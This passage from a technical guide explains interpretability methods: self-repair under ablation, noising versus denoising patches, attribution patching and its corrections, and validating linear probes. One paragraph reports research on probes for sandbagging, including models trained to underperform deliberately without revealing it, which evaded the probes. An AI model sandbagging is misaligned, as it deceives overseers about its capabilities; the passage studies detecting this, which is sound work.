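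For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. You would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of its input. Outside the late layers, the two measures had little correlation.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and recalculated the direct effect of every layer after it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, which they called erasure, and that these layers lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it.

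In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Measured by ablation alone, a layer that contributes 1 logit directly would therefore appear to contribute about 0.3. The response followed the loss most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how erasure and self-repair differ. The output is y = x + f, where x is a component that carries the input u, and f is a later component. With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With self-repair, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so y is always u. Ablating x doesn't change y in either case, even though y depends entirely on u with self-repair and not at all with erasure. Changing u distinguishes the two cases, which is a good reason to run the whole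 prompt with the variable changed before patching any single component.

### How large self-repair is, and what causes it

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looks for the effect in single heads rather than whole layers, and in ordinary training text rather than selected prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

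They found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. For some tokens, the later layers compensated for more than the ablation had removed, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. No single correction factor, such as dividing every total effect by 0.3, can therefore recover the direct effects.

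Part of the response turned out to be arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains gets larger. The change in the correct token's logit is:

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output has changed. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap the percentages between 0 and 100 and measured it on the 2% of tokens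 where each head contributed most. On those tokens, other components probably favour the same answer, which makes the rescaling stronger.

Another part of the repair comes from a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of tokens, so an analyst can't freeze the same set of neurons for every prompt.

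More recent work suggests that much of what looks like backup components activating is a loss of suppression. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some components already counteract others in the intact model, and that deletion only exposes this. On the task with Mary and John, all seven reachable heads that followed the paper's rule for how the response should scale were counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both reduced suppression and backup activation in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copied answers became almost inactive. When they then cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still responded but the backups didn't, so the backups probably react to changes that reach them through other components.

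Rushing and Nanda suggest, more speculatively, that the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains in it. If an early head fails to copy the name, the error remains, and a later head corrects it by copying the name. They note in support that the "backup" heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is damaged. However, heads that do more basic work, such as passing along the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this explanation.

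### The interaction inside a noising result

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive what a patch measures when a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the component, and Y the outcome, such as a logit difference. There are four runs:

- Y(a) is the outcome on the clean prompt with no patch.
- Y(a′) is the outcome on the corrupted prompt with no patch.
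- Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome on the corrupted prompt with M set to its clean value, which is denoising.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome on the clean prompt with M set to its corrupted value, which is noising.

The denoising effect is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat this as the component's own effect, because everything that bypasses M stays at its corrupted value. The noising effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which equals the component's own effect plus an interaction term:

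INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is the amount by which M's effect changes when the rest of the network goes from corrupted to clean. For the refund agent from the previous section, the logit difference was 2 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt, 1 after denoising and 1.5 after noising. M's own effect, measured by denoising, is 1 − (−1) = 2 logits, and INT is 2 − 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5. Noising therefore changes the logit difference by only 0.5, because other components make up for most of the loss when they have clean inputs.

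The name "own effect" can mislead, because denoising measures M's effect against a corrupted background, while noising measures it against a clean one. If the clean prompt is the factual run, the interaction is part of how that run worked, and subtracting it would give M's effect in a different run.

INT is zero if either M or everything that bypasses it has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of M and the rest on the outcome add, as they do when all the later computation is linear between the four runs. Otherwise, the size of INT is at most the product of the distance M moves, the distance the bypass moves, and the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between the four runs. Small changes to the prompt therefore tend to give a small INT.

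In 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, INT was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A patching method tested on these models can therefore look reliable and still fail on a trained one.

Because INT differs from component to component, noising and denoising rank components differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads both ways and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. It was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL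 on a task about which year comes later.

An analyst can get high agreement and still miss a component that matters. The four induction heads help detect that a name has appeared before. One of them ranked second when noising used unrelated names, but none ranked in the top 26 when it used swapped names.

### Backups, and heads that matter only in combination

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then looked at individual heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names in the corrupted version. The label L9H9 means layer 9, head 9. These values are in logits, and rounding makes some rows differ by 0.01:

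| Head | Role | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

Noising ranks the strongest name mover, L9H9, only 12th of 144 heads. The second strongest, L9H6, ranks 142nd, with a negative effect that would lead an analyst to think it works against the right name. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

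Denoising misses other heads. Nine heads detect the repeated name or pass on its position, and they affect the answer only through later heads that use this information. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high (L5H5, in 19th place). Restoring one of these heads alone has almost no effect because the rest of the chain is still processing a prompt in which no name is repeated.

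The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than its average. An analyst investigating one decision can't assume the average ranking holds for it.

A negative INT shows that something in the clean network makes the component less important, but it doesn't show what. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers were ablated, so their negative INT must come from other parts of the model. L10H2, whose INT was close to zero, did respond to the ablation, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The largest response came from L11H2, which lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 once the name movers were ablated. The changes across all eight backups sum to about 1.06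 logits, and more than half of that (0.60) comes from L11H2's reversal.

### Every patch flips the decision, but no deletion does

Redundancy can make patching and ablation disagree even when no component responds to the damage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds a number to a score and the sign of the score determines the decision.

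Suppose the refund agent pays if the score is positive and refuses if it is negative. In the factual run, two components each contribute −0.5, so the score is −1 and the agent refuses. On another prompt, each contributes +1 and the agent pays. Patching either component from that prompt into the factual run gives a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent pays. Deleting either component instead leaves a score of −0.5, so the agent still refuses. For any number of components from two upwards, the paper constructs a case in which patching any single component flips the decision but deleting any single component does not.

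Patching can miss a component that matters because it shifts the score by the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, while deleting the component shifts the score by its value in the factual run.

Some of the disagreement in this example comes from counting flipped decisions. The deletion moves the score halfway to zero, so an analyst who recorded the score would notice the effect. But if the component's value in the factual run were zero, deleting it would change neither the score nor the decision, although a patch could still flip the decision. INT wouldn't reveal this either, because it is always zero in a purely additive network.

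The paper reports a milder version in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching one MLP layer flipped the answer in 17 of 20 pairs, but the model still answered 57% of inputs correctly after the researchers edited the layer's weights to delete the directions involved. In real networks, deleting a head also changes what the MLP after it computes, so the simple formulas become less accurate.

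### What the remedies catch and what they cost

Patching in both directions is the improvement that needs the least extra compute. It doubles the number of patched runs, and INT can then be calculated without any more. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising can find all the inputs to an AND gate but not to an OR gate, and that denoising can find all the inputs to an OR gate but not to an AND gate. Both methods can find inputs whose effects add.

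When a decision combines AND and OR gates, noising and denoising can both miss components that matter. Suppose the refund agent pays if either the customer is within the return period and has a receipt, or a manager has approved the refund and the account is in good standing. All four conditions are true in the clean run and false in the corrupted run. If any one condition is corrupted in the clean run, the other pair is still true and the agent still pays. If any one is restored in the corrupted run, neither pair is complete and the agent still doesn't pay. The noising effect, the denoising effect and INT are therefore zero for each condition, although the four conditions together determine the decision.

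A backup that stays inactive in the intact model is just as hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. No score based on those quantities can distinguish the two, however many prompts the analyst uses. Gradient-based approximations also have trouble with effects that cancel.

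Patching groups of components can reveal both arrangements. In GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years, ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum, because each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

Choosing which groups to test is difficult because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by removing sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. Tests with random sets and with sets of heads that had the same role suggested that the circuit was complete. But a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the mismatch found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

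*Conditional Co-Ablation* makes the search manageable by starting from a known set of heads, the name movers. It ablates each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows in the second case. This takes 284 runs per prompt for 141 candidates. The ranking identified the documented backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

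But the analyst must already have the right starting set. When the researchers replaced the name movers with other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. An analyst who chose the starting set by noising would probably have left out L9H6. On other circuits, the average rank correlation between the ranking and measured repair was only 0.12.

Larger groups of components don't necessarily have larger effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favour the correct name when the circuit is intact but the wrong name when it is ablated. Patching the whole residual stream at one layer leaves no redundant copy behind, but it reproduces the other prompt's output whatever the mechanism, so it can't show where the variable is.

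Measuring direct effects avoids self-repair because it doesn't let later components respond. It also takes very little compute, since one ordinary run gives the direct effect of every component on the output. But it misses anything that works through later components. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. An activation at an earlier position can't directly affect the next token, because attention must first carry its information to the last position. A hidden variable that the model computes early, such as whether the return period has passed, may therefore have no direct effect even if it determines the decision. A head's direct effect can also exceed its actual influence on the output, when a later MLP erases most of what the head wrote.

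As smaller precautions, Rushing and Nanda recommend not replacing activations with zero and holding the rescaling factor S at its original value. These steps remove the arithmetic part of self-repair with little extra work, but they don't affect real backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held S fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth.

### Whether a low total effect is an error

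A defender of ablation can argue that a finding of no effect is still correct, because the total effect measures whether the outcome would change if this one component changed and the rest of the network responded as it normally does. That is also the useful measurement for an engineer who plans to disable a head to stop a behaviour, because a backup that restores the behaviour in the experiment will restore it in deployment.

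Repair may also do only limited harm to circuit tracing. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a component that loses 70% of its apparent effect may still stand out. That argument is weaker when repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers, or when it varies so much between components that it changes the ranking of borderline ones.

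The reply is right about components but not about variables, because the definition of dependence concerns the variable itself. Ablating one head changes the variable in only one of the places that carry it. The others keep their old value, and the backup heads can use them to restore the decision. In the example with Mary and John, the output barely depends on the three name movers when the rest of the network can respond, but swapping the names in the prompt shows that it depends almost entirely on which name the sentence repeats.

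## Fast approximations to patching and the effects they miss

Patching every component separately is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but too slow for a fine-grained search of a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, consider patching every neuron (a single number inside an MLP) at every position of a 1,024-token prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion such places to patch. At 100 runs a second, testing them all on one pair of prompts would take about ten months.

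Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects first and patch only the components with large estimates. If the estimate for an important component is close to zero, they don't test it.

### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, treats the outcome as a straight-line function of each activation. Let M(a) be the outcome, such as a logit difference, when one component has activation a and everything before it stays the same. Patching in a′ changes the outcome by M(a′) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion gives M(a′) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·(a′ − a), so:

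estimated effect = ∇M(a)·(a′ − a)

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the outcome changes with each number in the activation. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 1.5) in the corrupted run, and the gradient in the clean run is (0.5, −0.2). The estimated effect of noising is 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.2) × 0.5, or −1.1 logits. To estimate the effect of denoising, the analyst uses the gradient in the corrupted run.

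The approximation is fast because the backward pass, which developers also use to train networks, gives the gradient for every activation at once. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass are enough to estimate all 2.7 billion effects.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the estimates with real patches in two models that control robots and found a correlation of 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other. In several layers of the second model, the estimate was near zero while the real patch had a large negative effect. These patches replaced a whole layer's attention output, and Kramár and colleagues had warned that straight-line estimates may be poor for components that large.

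### Saturation

The estimate fails badly when the activation starts on a flat part of a curve, which often happens in attention. An attention head compares the current position's query vector with the key vector of each position it can read. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x measures how far that position's score is above the others.

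Suppose x is 6, so the head gives this position 99.8% of its attention. A patch that lowers x to 0 would reduce that weight to 50%, a change of −0.50. The estimate multiplies the slope at 6, about 0.0025, by the change in x, −6, which gives −0.015, about 34 times too small.

In the opposite direction, from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25, so the estimate is 1.5, about three times the true change. Saturation therefore makes the estimate miss a component's effect when the run that receives the patch is on the flat part of the curve.

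### Cancellation

Estimates can also go wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 logits and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

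### The two repairs in AtP*

AtP*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, has a separate repair for each problem.

To handle saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. This gives the correct change in attention in the sigmoid example, −0.50. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

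To reduce the effect of cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect of −1.8 passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.02. The combined score is (2.0 + 30 × 0.02)/31, or 0.084. This is still below the true effect of 0.2, but it is about four times the original estimate, so the component moves up the ranking.

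In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the important components in fewer runs than the other shortcuts, such as patching components in blocks, and AtP* missed fewer of these components than ordinary attribution patching did. On the pair of prompts that Kramár and colleagues show in detail, the attention repair accounted for most of the improvement. The repair for cancellation helps most when only one pair of prompts is tested, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

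The tests mainly covered noising. On the task with Mary and John, AtP* did notably worse at ranking the effects of denoising, and Kramár and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why.

### Bounding what the estimates missed

False positives are easy to correct. An analyst can patch the 1,000 components with the largest estimates, one run each, and discard those with no real effect. A false negative could be any of the billions of remaining components, and finding it would mean patching them all, which is the search the analyst was trying to avoid.

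The analyst can put an upper limit on the size of any single effect still missing. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of components, including each component with a probability of, say, 3%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that contain it with that of the groups that don't. If effects are additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and every run contributes to the estimate for every component.

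A significance test then gives an upper limit on the effects of components outside the top 1,000 or so. Its null hypothesis is, unusually, that at least one of these components has an effect of θ or more, and the limit is the smallest θ for which the data can reject this hypothesis. That requires rejecting an effect that large for every remaining component, so the component with the weakest evidence against such an effect determines the limit, and the test needs no further correction for the number of components.

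Suppose the analyst patches 10,000 groups, whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. About 300 groups contain any given component, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.03. If the largest difference among the remaining components is 0.02, the 99% limit is 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.03, or about 0.09 logits. Patching four times as many groups would halve the standard error.

This limit assumes that effects are roughly additive. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions, which is a reason to keep the groups small. The limit also applies to each component separately, so a billion neurons with effects below 0.09 could still matter a great deal together.

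### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a, the corrected estimate is:

∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Storing H would be impractical, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly (a Hessian-vector product). The same product gives a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

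R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a)·δ|)

An R near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound. At 1, the correction is as large as the estimate.

In the sigmoid example, the correction is −0.044, which brings the estimate to −0.059. The true change is −0.50, more than eight times as large. But R is about 3, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. Splitting the change into five equal steps and correcting at each one gives −0.488, within 2% of the true value.

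Zhang and Wang tested the method on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
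| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The headline error reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads are for a typical head, whose error was already small. The reductions vary much more for the heads that matter most, and one step more than doubled the error for those heads in Pythia-410M.

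Curvature probably accounts for only part of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from a to a′ and should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, which suggests some other mismatch between the estimates and the real patches.

Head L4H11 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, is an example of a false negative. Its true effect on the task with Mary and John is 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. R was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3.

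The score is less dependable overall. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and similar repairs address the wrong source of error. On their account, these repairs deal with the curve next to the patched component, such as the attention softmax, when most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. They offer three pieces of evidence:

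- Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature at the component, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04).
- A correction based on local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.
- On Pythia-410M's attention heads, AtP* lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the Hessian correction lowered it to 1.0%.

The first two comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Let f(z) be a neuron's output for input z, and M(f) the outcome as a function of that output. By the chain rule, the curvature of the outcome with respect to z is M′(f)·f″(z) + M″(f)·f′(z)². The first term is the local part, and it includes M′(f), the slope of everything downstream. Zhang and Wang compare against f″(z) without that slope. Because the slope differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be close to zero even if all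 the curvature were local. AtP* does include the downstream gradient, so the 750% error is little evidence about AtP*.

For the third comparison, Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP* because they had no official code. They describe its fix for cancellation as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks gradients through each layer in turn. They also measured the outputs of heads, while the original's fix for attention applies to queries and keys.

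Their results for neurons are evidence against this argument. In Pythia-410M, the typical error was 35.2% for patches just before a neuron's activation function (the curve that turns its input into its output) and 4.3% for patches just after it. Only that function lies between the two, so most of the error seems to arise there, right next to the patched component. The argument does hold for patches to a head's output. These come after the head's own softmax, so any error must come from later in the network, and the Hessian correction removed most of it.

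When a head attends to several positions with similar information, lowering one attention weight has little effect because softmax raises the others. Unlike the previous two methods, the one in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, 2025) is meant to count such components as important anyway, so it changes the backward pass. Exact patching also shows only a small effect for these components, which may be why Edin's method matched exact patching worse than uncorrected estimates did in 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 comparisons.

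### Correct the estimate or patch the component?

For a single doubtful component, a real patch is usually the better choice. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches. The patch also gives the exact effect. They compared several methods on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, using the task with Mary and John. Error here is the total error as a share of the total effect:

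| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| One-step Hessian correction for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step Hessian correction for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| 256 real patches, with the other estimates shifted | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Real patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

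Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336.

Computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together takes much less compute, but it mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others. Among the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times that of its own curvature.

The reliability score has a similar problem, because it requires computing the same product as the correction. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only flagged components gives 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation, but the 28% seems to leave out the computation needed to score every component.

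The method in the fifth row, from Zhang and colleagues, uses 64 of its 256 patches on neurons drawn from across the range of estimates. It then shifts the estimates for all unpatched neurons by the median error in that sample. This works because errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. Calculating the shift from the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings. The shift hardly matters to an analyst who only wants the biggest effects, because patching the largest estimates already found nearly all of the top ten.

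### A working procedure

An analyst should first count the components. If there are only a few thousand, it is simplest to patch them all. Otherwise, these four steps use each method for what it does best:

1. Estimate every effect with attribution patching, recalculating the attention weights for queries and keys. For a single pair of prompts, add the repair for cancellation.
2. Flag small estimates that look doubtful. Two cheap warning signs are a large change in attention weights between the prompts and an estimate that jumps when one layer's gradient is blocked. Save the reliability score for a short list.
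3. Patch the components with the largest estimates, the flagged ones, and a random sample of the rest. If the sample's estimates don't track its real effects, as in the second robot model, discard the ranking and patch larger blocks instead.
4. Patch random groups of the remaining components to find the upper limit on any single effect still missing.

The result should include that limit, for example "no other neuron changes the logit difference by more than 0.09, with 99% confidence". The limit applies only to patching one component alone, so it doesn't rule out components whose effects are hidden by self-repair, and exact patching would miss those too.

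## Training a probe and reading its accuracy

An analyst can use a probe to check that two prompts differ in a hidden variable before patching, or to sort hundreds of recorded runs by that variable without changing any of them. But the probe's accuracy may be high because it picks up cues in the text, or low because the analyst chose the layer or label badly.

### The procedure

Suppose the analyst wants to read whether the refund agent takes a customer to be within the 30-day return period.

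1. Define the label before training anything. Here it is 1 if the customer bought the item at most 30 days ago, and 0 otherwise.
2. Run the model on many varied prompts. For each one, store the residual stream vector h at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the decision.
3. Group prompts that share a template or a source, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.
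4. Fit a logistic regression to the training set. It chooses weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) predicts the labels as well as possible. A penalty on large weights is usual, because a vector of several thousand numbers can fit a few hundred labels perfectly by accident.
5. Score the probe on the test groups.

Cross-validation repeats steps 3 to 5 until every group has served as test data.

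Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, followed this procedure with physics problems grouped in families of four. The problems in a family differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A family counted as sensitive if changing the detail could lower the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more, a threshold the researchers fixed before training. They trained the probe on 134 families and scored it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 135. Splitting the prompts at random would have put near-copies of the same problem in both the training and test sets, and the probe could have scored well by recognising the problem.

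Mishra and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random sensitive family a higher score than a random stable one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. The best of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.760. Picking the best layer on the test data inflates the AUROC, so *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer using the training data alone. Testing on new data is an even better check. On 15 families that Mishra and colleagues built later, a probe with frozen weights had an AUROC of 0.820, but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, so part of its success probably came from telling the types apart.

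### A proxy in two senses

The label in step 1 records a fact about the order in the prompt, because nobody can directly observe what the agent found. If the agent miscounts the days, the label is 1 while the agent's finding is 0. When the probe disagrees with the label, it may have correctly detected the agent's mistaken finding, or it may have got the finding wrong. The accuracy figure counts both cases as errors. Labels taken from the model's own behaviour, like those for the physics problems, avoid this problem, but a probe trained on them may detect the coming decision instead of what led to it.

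An analyst who compares payment rates between runs the probe marks "yes" and runs it marks "no" is using the probe's output in place of the variable, so the probe's mistakes carry over into the comparison.

### What the accuracy has to beat

A forum post describes an experiment with a variable that the text never states. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read about 4,000 simulated login sessions. Three failed attempts lock the account, and logging out resets the count. The error message is the same each time, so a reader who doesn't count can't tell two failures from a locked account. A linear probe predicted which of six states the session was in:

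| Method | All positions | Positions where the order of events matters |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state | 20% | not given |
| Classifier that sees only the transcript's words | 76.9% | 53% |
| Best possible method that ignores order | not given | 60.4% |
| Probe on the activations | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The probe beats guessing by 69 points but beats the text classifier by only 12. The second column is better evidence, because a probe that detected only which events occurred and how often could not have exceeded 60.4% accuracy.

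*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both the majority class and a text classifier. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a broader set of baselines, including short character sequences, text statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the token vectors before the network processes them.

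A text classifier only tests whether simple cues in the text could account for the probe's accuracy. The activations are computed from the text, so a powerful enough classifier could match any probe. If the classifier and the probe are equally accurate, that is weak evidence against a hidden variable. For example, if every order record states the number of days since purchase, the classifier may do as well as the probe even though the agent has worked out the answer and relies on it.

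How much a probe's accuracy depends on the text varies widely. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for behaviours such as sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. For models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. This suggests that probes may not find variables that the output doesn't show. However, the probes in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that safety classifiers had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset, while text features caught 7% to 56%.

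The text classifier should be given all the text the model had processed by the point where the probe is applied. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat a prompt-only classifier modestly before the model reasoned and by a lot afterwards. The paper concludes that the model comes to represent more about its decision while reasoning. That may be right, but the probes' advantage could also have grown because the written reasoning states the decision, and a comparison with a prompt-only classifier can't rule this out.

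The comparison should also include simple measures of the model's output. For the physics problems, the probe scored 0.760 and a text classifier scored 0.651, but a classifier using the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.727, which Mishra and colleagues treat as on par with the probe.

### Untrained networks

Even a network with random weights mixes information from earlier tokens into its activations, so a probe can sometimes recover a variable without the network having been trained. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by a process with four hidden states, and used a probe to recover the probabilities of those states given the tokens so far. In the easiest setting, the probe explained 92.5% of the variance. But its error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.029 on the trained network, 0.032 on an untrained one, and 0.027 when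 the probe's input was only the last four tokens.

Such a result removes the evidence that the network learned to represent the variable, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the variable. When X swapped activations between sequences in the same setting, the output changed much more if the activations came from different recovered states than if they came from the same one.

### Control tasks

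A flexible probe may learn to do the task on its own, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by also training the probe on a control task. Their real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to a word. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

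| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

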